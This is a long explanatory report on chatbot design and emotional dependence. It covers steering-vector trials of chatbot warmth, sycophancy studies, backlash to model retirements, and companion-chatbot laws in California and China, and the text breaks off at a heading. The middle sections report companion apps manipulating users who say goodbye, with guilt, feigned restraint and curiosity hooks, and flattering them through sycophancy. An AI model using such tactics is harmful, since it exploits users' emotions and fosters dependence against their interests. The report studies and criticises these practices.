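Piet needed comfort before he started using ChatGPT, but he might not have become dependent on it if its replies had been impersonal. Surveys can't separate the effect of a user's needs from the effect of the chatbot's manner, because people choose their own chatbots and those who most want comfort may pick the warmest. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same chatbot.

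### Five levels of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed more about "themselves", while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues took an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and used thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies to find a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that made warm replies more likely. Adding the pattern while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder. The researchers could therefore set a dose, as in a drug trial, of −1, −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 or 1. Steering also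 stopped participants from undoing the treatment. In tests at slightly stronger doses, asking the chatbot to act more like a friend or more like a tool barely changed its manner, whereas chatbots controlled only by written instructions changed a lot.

The trial had 2,028 participants, who matched the UK adult population in age, gender and race. About 400 people received each dose. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

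At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Those with a warm version rated their sadness 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a cold one. They also felt more understood (by 10 points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 6 points).

This is good evidence that design affects attachment, but weaker evidence that it affects dependence, because someone can be a little sad when a conversation ends and still be fine afterward. The comparison was also between warm chatbots and deliberately cold ones, so part of the gap may come from how unpleasant the cold ones were.

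Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because the warmest version seemed overdone. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 existing models and put the typical one released in 2025 at about 0.28. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact peak is unknown, but the results suggest that ordinary general-purpose chatbots were already fairly close to it. A company could increase attachment by making its assistant slightly friendlier, even if it didn't intend to build a companion.

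Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week increased over the same period, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so they may have been sorry that the study was ending.

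The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependence because they liked the chatbot less over the month but became sadder when conversations ended. This definition is much too loose to give a rate of dependence, because it used only the direction of each change and ignored its size. A person who liked the chatbot less as the novelty wore off, and whose sadness rose from 10 to 12, could count. The pattern appeared in about one more person in every 23 with warm versions. The difference rose to one in 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one. Some of this difference may arise because the warm versions were more appealing at first, which left more room for liking to decline.

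After a month, a chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version of the chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

The topic of conversation may have mattered as much as the chatbot's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while warmth added only 2.7 points. However, the reliance measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and conversations about policy offer little advice to act on. The personal group also ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than the policy group. But they did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so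 the personal conversations may have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it.

### Whether design affects everyone

Two thirds of Kirk and colleagues' participants had not used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, so warmth can probably influence people who weren't looking for a companion. But an average change of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6 or that one person in ten moved by 60. The main results don't show whether lonely or depressed participants reacted more strongly. The overall effects remained after the researchers accounted for participants' initial attitudes to AI, but enthusiasts and sceptics may still have reacted differently.

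Even a feature that affects everyone equally could do most of its harm to people who are already vulnerable. Suppose people become dependent when they reach 80 on some scale, and a warmer chatbot adds 6 points to everyone's score. Someone at 76 would become dependent, while someone at 30 would still be far below the threshold. So even if the average effect in the general population is small, most new cases could come from a small group who were already close to the threshold.

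### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Some companion chatbots make it awkward for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps produced emotionally manipulative replies: PolyBuzz after 59% of goodbyes, Talkie after 57%, Replika after 31%, Character.AI after 26.5% and Chai after 13.5%. The wellness app Flourish produced none, so a company can evidently build a friendly chatbot that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

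The researchers then asked 1,161 adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five messages based on the real apps. After that, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds |
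| Guilt: the chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to answer a question first | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to tell | 16% | 98 seconds |

The experiment did not include a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

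The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. The pushier replies mostly annoyed people, who wrote back to complain or to repeat that they were leaving. Many were still polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

De Freitas and colleagues repeated the hint test with a representative sample of 1,160 American adults. The hint worked again, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People therefore don't need to be lonely or attached to a chatbot to fall for it. The researchers did not test how long the other replies kept a representative sample talking.

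The paper's main figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but it is that large mostly because people sent an average of only 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell. An extra minute of chatting is also far from dependence. Some of these tactics might even protect people by putting them off the app. In another experiment, participants who read the guilt or restraint messages were much more likely than those who read a neutral one to say they would consider quitting. The hint had no such effect. It is the more worrying tactic because people stay longest after it and don't seem to resent it.

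De Freitas predicts that tactics such as guilt will work better on users who are attached to a companion, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. He suggests that adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, may be particularly vulnerable. These predictions are plausible, but the experiments so far were too short to test them.

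### Memory, availability, agreement and voice

A chatbot that remembers details of a user's life may seem to know them, and switching to another would mean starting again. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that could use summaries of their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. But memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their well-being, and it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend. Warm versions of the chatbot also gave people the impression that it remembered them, even when it had no memory.

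A chatbot's memory may add less to the risk of dependence than people assume, at least at first. But four weeks of short conversations give a chatbot little to remember, and a user could be much more reluctant to lose two years of shared history.

The effect of constant availability is harder to assess. De Freitas argues that people become unusually attached to companion chatbots partly because they are always there and always validate the user's feelings. This fits Piet, who can write to ChatGPT at two in the morning without waking anybody. But Kirk and colleagues limited everyone to short weekday conversations, so their trial didn't test the effect of round-the-clock access. De Freitas would keep constant availability, because reliable comfort can also make people more secure, but would remove simulated distress and abrupt updates.

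There is more evidence about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

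Many people enjoy agreement, but 45.4% preferred one of the other two chatbots, and a preference formed in a few minutes can fade, as the preference for warmth did. Agreement may also account for some of what Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth. When they tested their model across a slightly wider range of warmth settings, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. A warm chatbot that sometimes disagreed with users might have produced less attachment or the same amount.

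The effect of voice is unclear, because the two versions of the OpenAI and MIT trial conflict. In a study of Reddit posts, one user found it especially hard to stop using a chatbot after giving it the voice of a celebrity they had a crush on. This suggests that which voice a chatbot has might matter more than whether it speaks.

### Role-play and three kinds of addiction

Shen and colleagues, who collected that account, think different people become addicted because of different features. They identified three somewhat overlapping patterns of addiction in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted.

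The largest group, with 125 entries, was absorbed in role-play. These users invented stories or talked to fictional characters, and some came to prefer this to their own lives. They blamed being able to customise characters and plots and to run several chats at once, which meant that no story ever had to end. In 22 of these entries, the writer already had maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life.

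Another 86 entries were about attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, and loneliness came up in 23 of them. These users blamed the chatbots' constant agreement and design that played on their feelings. Character.AI, for example, warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Only 13 entries described endless questions and answers, and two of these gave the speed of the replies as a cause. Nora could develop this problem without ever wanting comfort from ChatGPT, if she started looking up one thing after another until midnight.

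If Shen and colleagues are right, making a chatbot less affectionate would help some lonely users but do little for a daydreamer, who may be hooked on the plot. The accounts of quitting support this to some extent. Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies helped in 18 of the 19 entries that mentioned them, and most of those entries came from role-players. Spending more time with people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players who did.

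These numbers are small: only 22 of the 125 role-play entries blamed customisation, and 13 of the 86 companion entries blamed agreement. Users may also be wrong about why they found the chatbots hard to stop using. Some role-players may also be emotionally dependent. Among entries that described any symptoms, 17% of the role-players' and 22% of the companion users' mentioned distress when they couldn't use the chatbot. The evidence on role-play so far comes almost entirely from users' own explanations, which a trial like Kirk and colleagues' could test by limiting how many stories randomly chosen users can run at once.

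### When a chatbot suddenly changes

People may not realize how much they depend on a chatbot until it changes, so their reactions to a major update are a rough measure of that dependence.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of two such updates by De Freitas and others at Harvard. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with the cooler GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum.

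Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages cover only posts about loss, so they don't show how many users were in crisis. An unpopular update also prompts posts from people who would not otherwise have posted that month.

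The protest over GPT-4o's removal was partly about practical matters. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the first days after the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the right to choose which model they used. Someone like Nora could have joined the protest because GPT-5 handled her manuals badly.

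OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again before the retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

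The protest continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about keeping GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026. People's reasons included the relationship they had built through long use and doubts that the replacement was good enough. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so many people had got used to its manner without choosing it.

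A broader comparison suggests that the effect on users depends on what a company removes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose in Reddit communities straight after these events. The rise partly reflects how the events were chosen, because the researchers included changes that didn't cut off access entirely only if users were known to have reacted badly. The differences between events are more informative. Several kinds of distress, including loneliness and suicidal expression, rose more when a change took away features that users' relationships depended on.

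These studies provide little evidence about which users were most affected. According to De Freitas, signs of poor mental health and wanting the old version back were more common among users who had written about the chatbot as an attachment partner. This is consistent with updates exposing dependence, but it doesn't explain why those users became attached. The researchers had no measures of users' loneliness, attachment style or mental health from before the updates. De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much of the reaction comes from individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline, though he suspects that both these differences and the apps' design play a part.

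Some evidence suggests that people's sense of loss depends on how they see the chatbot and how it ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), cited by Do and colleagues, found that users' reactions depended partly on how human they thought their companion was and how final the loss seemed. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended made people feel less loss, particularly those who were more attached. Comparing the two protests over GPT-4o would be a poor test of whether warnings help. OpenAI gave users far more time to prepare for the second removal, but by then most people had moved to newer models, and those who remained were probably the ones who found it hardest to let go.

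## What laws and companies now do to protect users

Most current protections were a response to deaths rather than to research on dependence. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*, she alleged that the chatbot coached him into taking his own life. The developer and Google, which she also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

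The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers intended to file more. A ruling in the Raine case would not settle whether ChatGPT makes other people dependent on it.

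In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission uses orders like these to study an industry, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

This history probably helps explain why so many of the measures concern minors and self-harm. Few would do much for Piet, an adult who is not in crisis but can't settle without ChatGPT.

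### Minors

Character.AI has gone further than most companies. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day, then gradually reduced the limit. They can still use the app for other things, such as making stories and videos. The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18, so it also introduced age checks.

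OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off its memory or voice, and be notified if the teenager seems to be in serious distress. The teenager has to agree to the link, and in Kim and colleagues' study, the adolescents who preferred a warmer chatbot had worse family relationships, so the controls may miss some of the teenagers most drawn to ChatGPT for comfort.

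In January 2026 OpenAI also began to predict users' ages from signals such as how old an account is and when the person is usually active. If the system classifies someone as probably under 18, or if the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age. This protects some teenagers whose parents have never heard of the parental controls, but it doesn't stop teenagers from talking to ChatGPT about their day every night.

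The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go much further. Senator Warner's office (2026) says it would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would also criminalize knowingly offering minors companions that solicit sexual content. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, lists "emotional companions" among the dangers, alongside sexual content and encouragement to self-harm.

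The effect of the ban would depend on what counts as a companion. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) describes companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes the bill, thinks the bill would keep children off chatbots entirely. If a court read the definition that broadly, the ban could cover ChatGPT as well as Replika.

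The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it as of late June. If the Senate passes it, the bill will still need to pass the House of Representatives and get the president's signature. If it hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress is considering several other proposals. The House passed a package of child safety bills in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless". Senator John Curtis, who introduced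 the separate SAFE KIDS Act in June, said that parents deserve confidence that AI tools are not "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

State legislators have been even busier, with nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from such laws. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would leave many people who use them for comfort without the laws' protection.

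Australia's industry codes instead regulate content. Since March 2026, they have required companion chatbot providers to keep children away from sexually explicit and self-harm material, including by checking users' ages.

### Users who seem distressed or reliant

OpenAI also has protections that depend on what a person writes. ChatGPT can move a sensitive conversation to a model that OpenAI considers safer. This applies to adults as well as teenagers and doesn't require a diagnosis. But it can only respond to distress that the system detects, so it may miss people like Piet. The switch might also upset some of the people it is meant to help, just as the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 upset some users.

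In October 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to respond differently to signs of emotional reliance. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, "not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. This is better than agreeing that people are disappointing. But the model also offers to be there at any time and ends by asking why the user finds AI easier to talk to, which invites them to keep chatting.

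OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT would notify if the user might need support. A notification might prompt the contact to call the user. The feature would not help people who have nobody to name, and some of them probably need support most.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models before release. Previously, its standard tests in this area covered only suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI delays or fixes models that do badly, the change could protect all ChatGPT users, including those whose dependence the system would never detect.

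### Protections for every user

The simplest protection for all users is to tell them they are talking to a machine. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to do this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, whatever the user's age. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions and directs people in crisis to hotlines.

A notice could help someone who has begun to believe that a character is alive, but it is less likely to help dependent users who already know they are talking to an AI, as some of the teenagers on Reddit did.

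Rules against manipulative design would deal with the product itself. California nearly adopted one for users of all ages, and China has adopted several.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and smart speakers. ChatGPT probably counts, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company advertises it.

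A company must tell users of any age that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also publish details of its protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

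The duties are stricter when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date does not get these protections unless the company learns that the user is a minor.

California's SB 243 never mentions emotional dependence, though an early version came closer to addressing it. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee, that version would have required companies to send all users reminders every three hours and to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing. The final law has no such design limits. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, amendments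 also removed the reminders for adults and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

California added more protections for minors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. SB 1119 also amends the part of SB 243 that sets out companies' duties to users (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January.

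### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't offer such interaction, so a chatbot that only helped Nora with her manuals would be exempt. It is less clear whether the rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that also comforts people.

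The rules ban providers from pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers also must not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

The ban's scope is less clear because translators disagree about its wording. In City-Yuwa's version and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the offence requires damaged relationships as well as induced dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or", which would make inducing dependence enough by itself. On the first reading, a company might be safe if its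 dependent user had no close relationships to damage. On either reading, regulators would find it as hard as researchers do to show that a chatbot caused someone's dependence.

| Duty | California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025 | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Known minors, and anyone who might be misled | All users |
| Remind users to take a break or watch their time | Known minors, every three hours | All users, every two hours of continuous use |
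| Respond to a crisis | All users: referral to a crisis service | All users: assistance, and a call or message to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Respond to signs of dependence | None | All users: a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI |
| Let users leave easily | None | All users |
| Restrict relationships with minors | Sexual content only | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Protect older users | None | Guidance and risk warnings |

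Latham & Watkins' summary applies the two-hour reminders only to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies them to everyone.

Under the rule about leaving, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to stop, and must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This seems to rule out hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to tell them, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. But the rule refers to requests made through on-screen controls, voice commands or keywords, and it's unclear whether typing "I should go to bed" would count.

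Providers must also notify users before closing a service, if possible. That could help people who are attached to a companion prepare for losing it. The rule doesn't clearly cover updates that keep the service running but change the chatbot's personality, which upset many users of Replika and ChatGPT.

Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any of these services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode that offers time limits and lets parents block particular characters, restrict spending and see an overview of use. The duty to identify minors is stronger than California's original one, because a provider can't simply accept the birth date a child enters.

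China's choice of groups is open to criticism. A psychologist quoted by Xinhua (2026) says children and older adults are more prone to emotional attachment to AI, but the evidence on age is too limited to confirm this. 董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules use a single standard to define vulnerable groups, and propose also considering mental condition.

The protections for all users partly make up for this. If Piet used a Chinese companion app, it would have to respond when it detected that he was becoming dependent, even though he is neither young nor old. That might not help him much, since the rules require only a reminder that he is talking to AI, which he already knows. He uses ChatGPT often but not for hours on end, so he might never see a two-hour reminder. The ban on inducing dependence could help him more if it led the company to make the chatbot's replies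 less gushing.

The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would be a much greater threat to a popular app. Shortly before the rules took effect, three major platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua, which does not say whether the rules were the reason.

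*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compared an earlier draft of China's rules with the New York and California laws. The American laws mostly let people decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. This contrast fits the final texts quite well, although the GUARD Act would move the United States closer to China's approach for minors.

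### Whether these measures reduce dependence

OpenAI has published the most detailed results, but they concern ChatGPT's replies and not its users. It tested the October 2025 update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance. In this automated test, 97% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.

Mental health clinicians judged 507 replies to such conversations and found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the fall of about 80% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians used a different older model as their baseline and the test conversations were deliberately hard. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across all the mental health topics. It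 seems safe to conclude that the replies got better by OpenAI's standards, but the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

Better replies may not make anyone less dependent. Someone could read every night that they deserve human company, find the message kind, and come back the next night for more. To measure the effect on users, OpenAI would need to ask them how they cope without ChatGPT or check whether they turn to other people more often, but its announcement reports no such data.

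The two laws won't fill this gap by themselves. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. A company could comply without knowing how many of its users are dependent. China requires providers to assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must cover how long people use the service and how it handles emergencies, but the rules don't specifically list dependence.

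Companies could easily test some of these measures. For example, OpenAI could show break reminders to a random half of its heavy users and ask both halves about dependence three months later. Researchers could also use Character.AI's ban to compare users just under 18, who lost their characters, with those just over 18, who kept them. They would need to track the younger group's use of other apps, because a 17-year-old locked out of Character.AI can take the same conversation to ChatGPT.

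## Whether protections should be targeted or universal

Character.AI bars only under-18s from open-ended chat, while New York requires companion chatbots to remind all users that they aren't talking to a human. The ban is a targeted protection, meant for users whom a company identifies as higher risk, and the reminder is a universal one. Supporters of the two approaches disagree partly about facts, especially how well anyone can predict who will become dependent. They also disagree about how much it is fair to burden the many people who never would.

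### The case for targeting

Most people don't need protection from chatbots. Break reminders would only annoy someone using ChatGPT to translate a manual, and making it colder wouldn't help them either. A few people accounted for most of the signs of dependence in both the ChatGPT voice records and the donated companion chats, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also places the risk with a subset of users. A company that focused on those few could offer them more substantial help, such as a conversation with a trained person, which it could hardly provide to 900 million people.

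Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for something like targeted protections. In August 2025 he wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but a small percentage can't (TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*). That October he defended plans to let adults have erotica and a more human-like ChatGPT, but said OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025). He also wanted to help people reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

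Altman has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since universal rules would constrain ChatGPT for all its users. His remarks also concern delusion and crisis more than dependence, and Piet is neither delusional nor in crisis. But the objection to paternalism is valid regardless of who makes it. Some people get real comfort from a companion chatbot, and a few of the students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts may well be right.

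Restricting emotional conversation for all users could backfire. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that people who lose it on one platform don't gain human company, and may move to less regulated models. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites evidence that abrupt refusals can cause distress, and describes one-size-fits-all safeguards as ineffective.

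### The case for protecting everyone

People who need help are much easier to identify once they are in trouble than beforehand. In Suh and colleagues' small study, personal characteristics did little to explain who had problems a year later. Xu and colleagues note that someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be by March, after a divorce, a diagnosis or a lost job. Piet was still ringing his sister when he opened his account, so he would probably have passed if OpenAI had assessed him then.

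*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people never set out to get emotional support from AI. For example, a worker asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and finds the reply comforting. The next time something goes wrong, the worker is a little more likely to open ChatGPT and a little less likely to call a friend. Rules aimed at lonely people or companion apps would not cover this worker.

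Their main evidence comes from the OpenAI and MIT trial, which asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned open-ended conversations, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people assigned impersonal topics.

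The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is fairly good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do it again. Shi and colleagues go further and call the shift a feature of "ordinary exposure", but the trial gave the personal group a new personal prompt every day, which is not how most people use ChatGPT. The open-ended group is a better guide to ordinary use. A changed preference is also very different from dependence, and the conversation topic had no significant effect on dependence.

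The case for universal protection rests on more than this trial. Warmer chatbots increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' sample of ordinary British adults. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. A company can also change its product for everyone without finding out who is lonely or depressed.

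The two sides disagree more about restrictions than about design. If Replika stopped pleading with people to stay when they say goodbye, users would lose nothing of value, so the charge of paternalism is weak. The charge is stronger against a cap on how much a chatbot can remember from emotional conversations, which Shi and colleagues also propose. Under the cap, an isolated user might have to explain her husband's death again every week. The benefit is also doubtful, because memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

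### Where most cases would come from

Concentrating protections on the people at highest risk can miss most of the people who come to harm. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* explains that a large group at low or moderate risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. In the figures Rose used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but they had 78% of all babies and about half of those with the condition.

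In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 are at higher risk and 3% of them become emotionally dependent, compared with 1% of the other 800. That makes 6 cases in the higher-risk group and 8 among the rest. Even a protection that worked perfectly for the higher-risk group would therefore miss 8 of the 14 cases, or 57%.

Real protections prevent only some cases, which can also favour the universal approach. A targeted measure that prevented half the cases among the 200 would prevent three. A universal measure half as effective would prevent a quarter of all 14 cases, or 3.5 on average, but five times as many people would have to put up with it.

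Rose's argument depends heavily on how much more at risk the high-risk group is. For a fifth of users to account for 80% of cases, they would need 16 times the risk of everyone else. Nothing in the research on loneliness, attachment style or age suggests a difference that large. But someone who has told a chatbot several times this month that they can't cope without it might well have more than 16 times the average risk, so the argument is much weaker against targeting by recent behaviour.

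The choice between targeted and universal protections also depends on what counts as harm, as research on gambling shows. *National burden of gambling in Japan* found that non-risk and low-risk gamblers made up more than 60% of those harmed, but the common harms included having less in savings and spending less on recreation. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* describes critics' worry that a low threshold for harm produces this pattern almost automatically. In the better studies covered by *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, the most severe harm was mostly among problem gamblers.

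Whether protections against chatbot dependence should be targeted or universal probably depends on what counts as harm. If being slightly less inclined to call a friend counts, most of the harm will be among ordinary users, and only universal measures can do much about it. If harm means something like going home early because ChatGPT is down, far fewer people will be affected, and a reminder shown to all users is unlikely to be enough for them.

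### How often a screening system would be wrong

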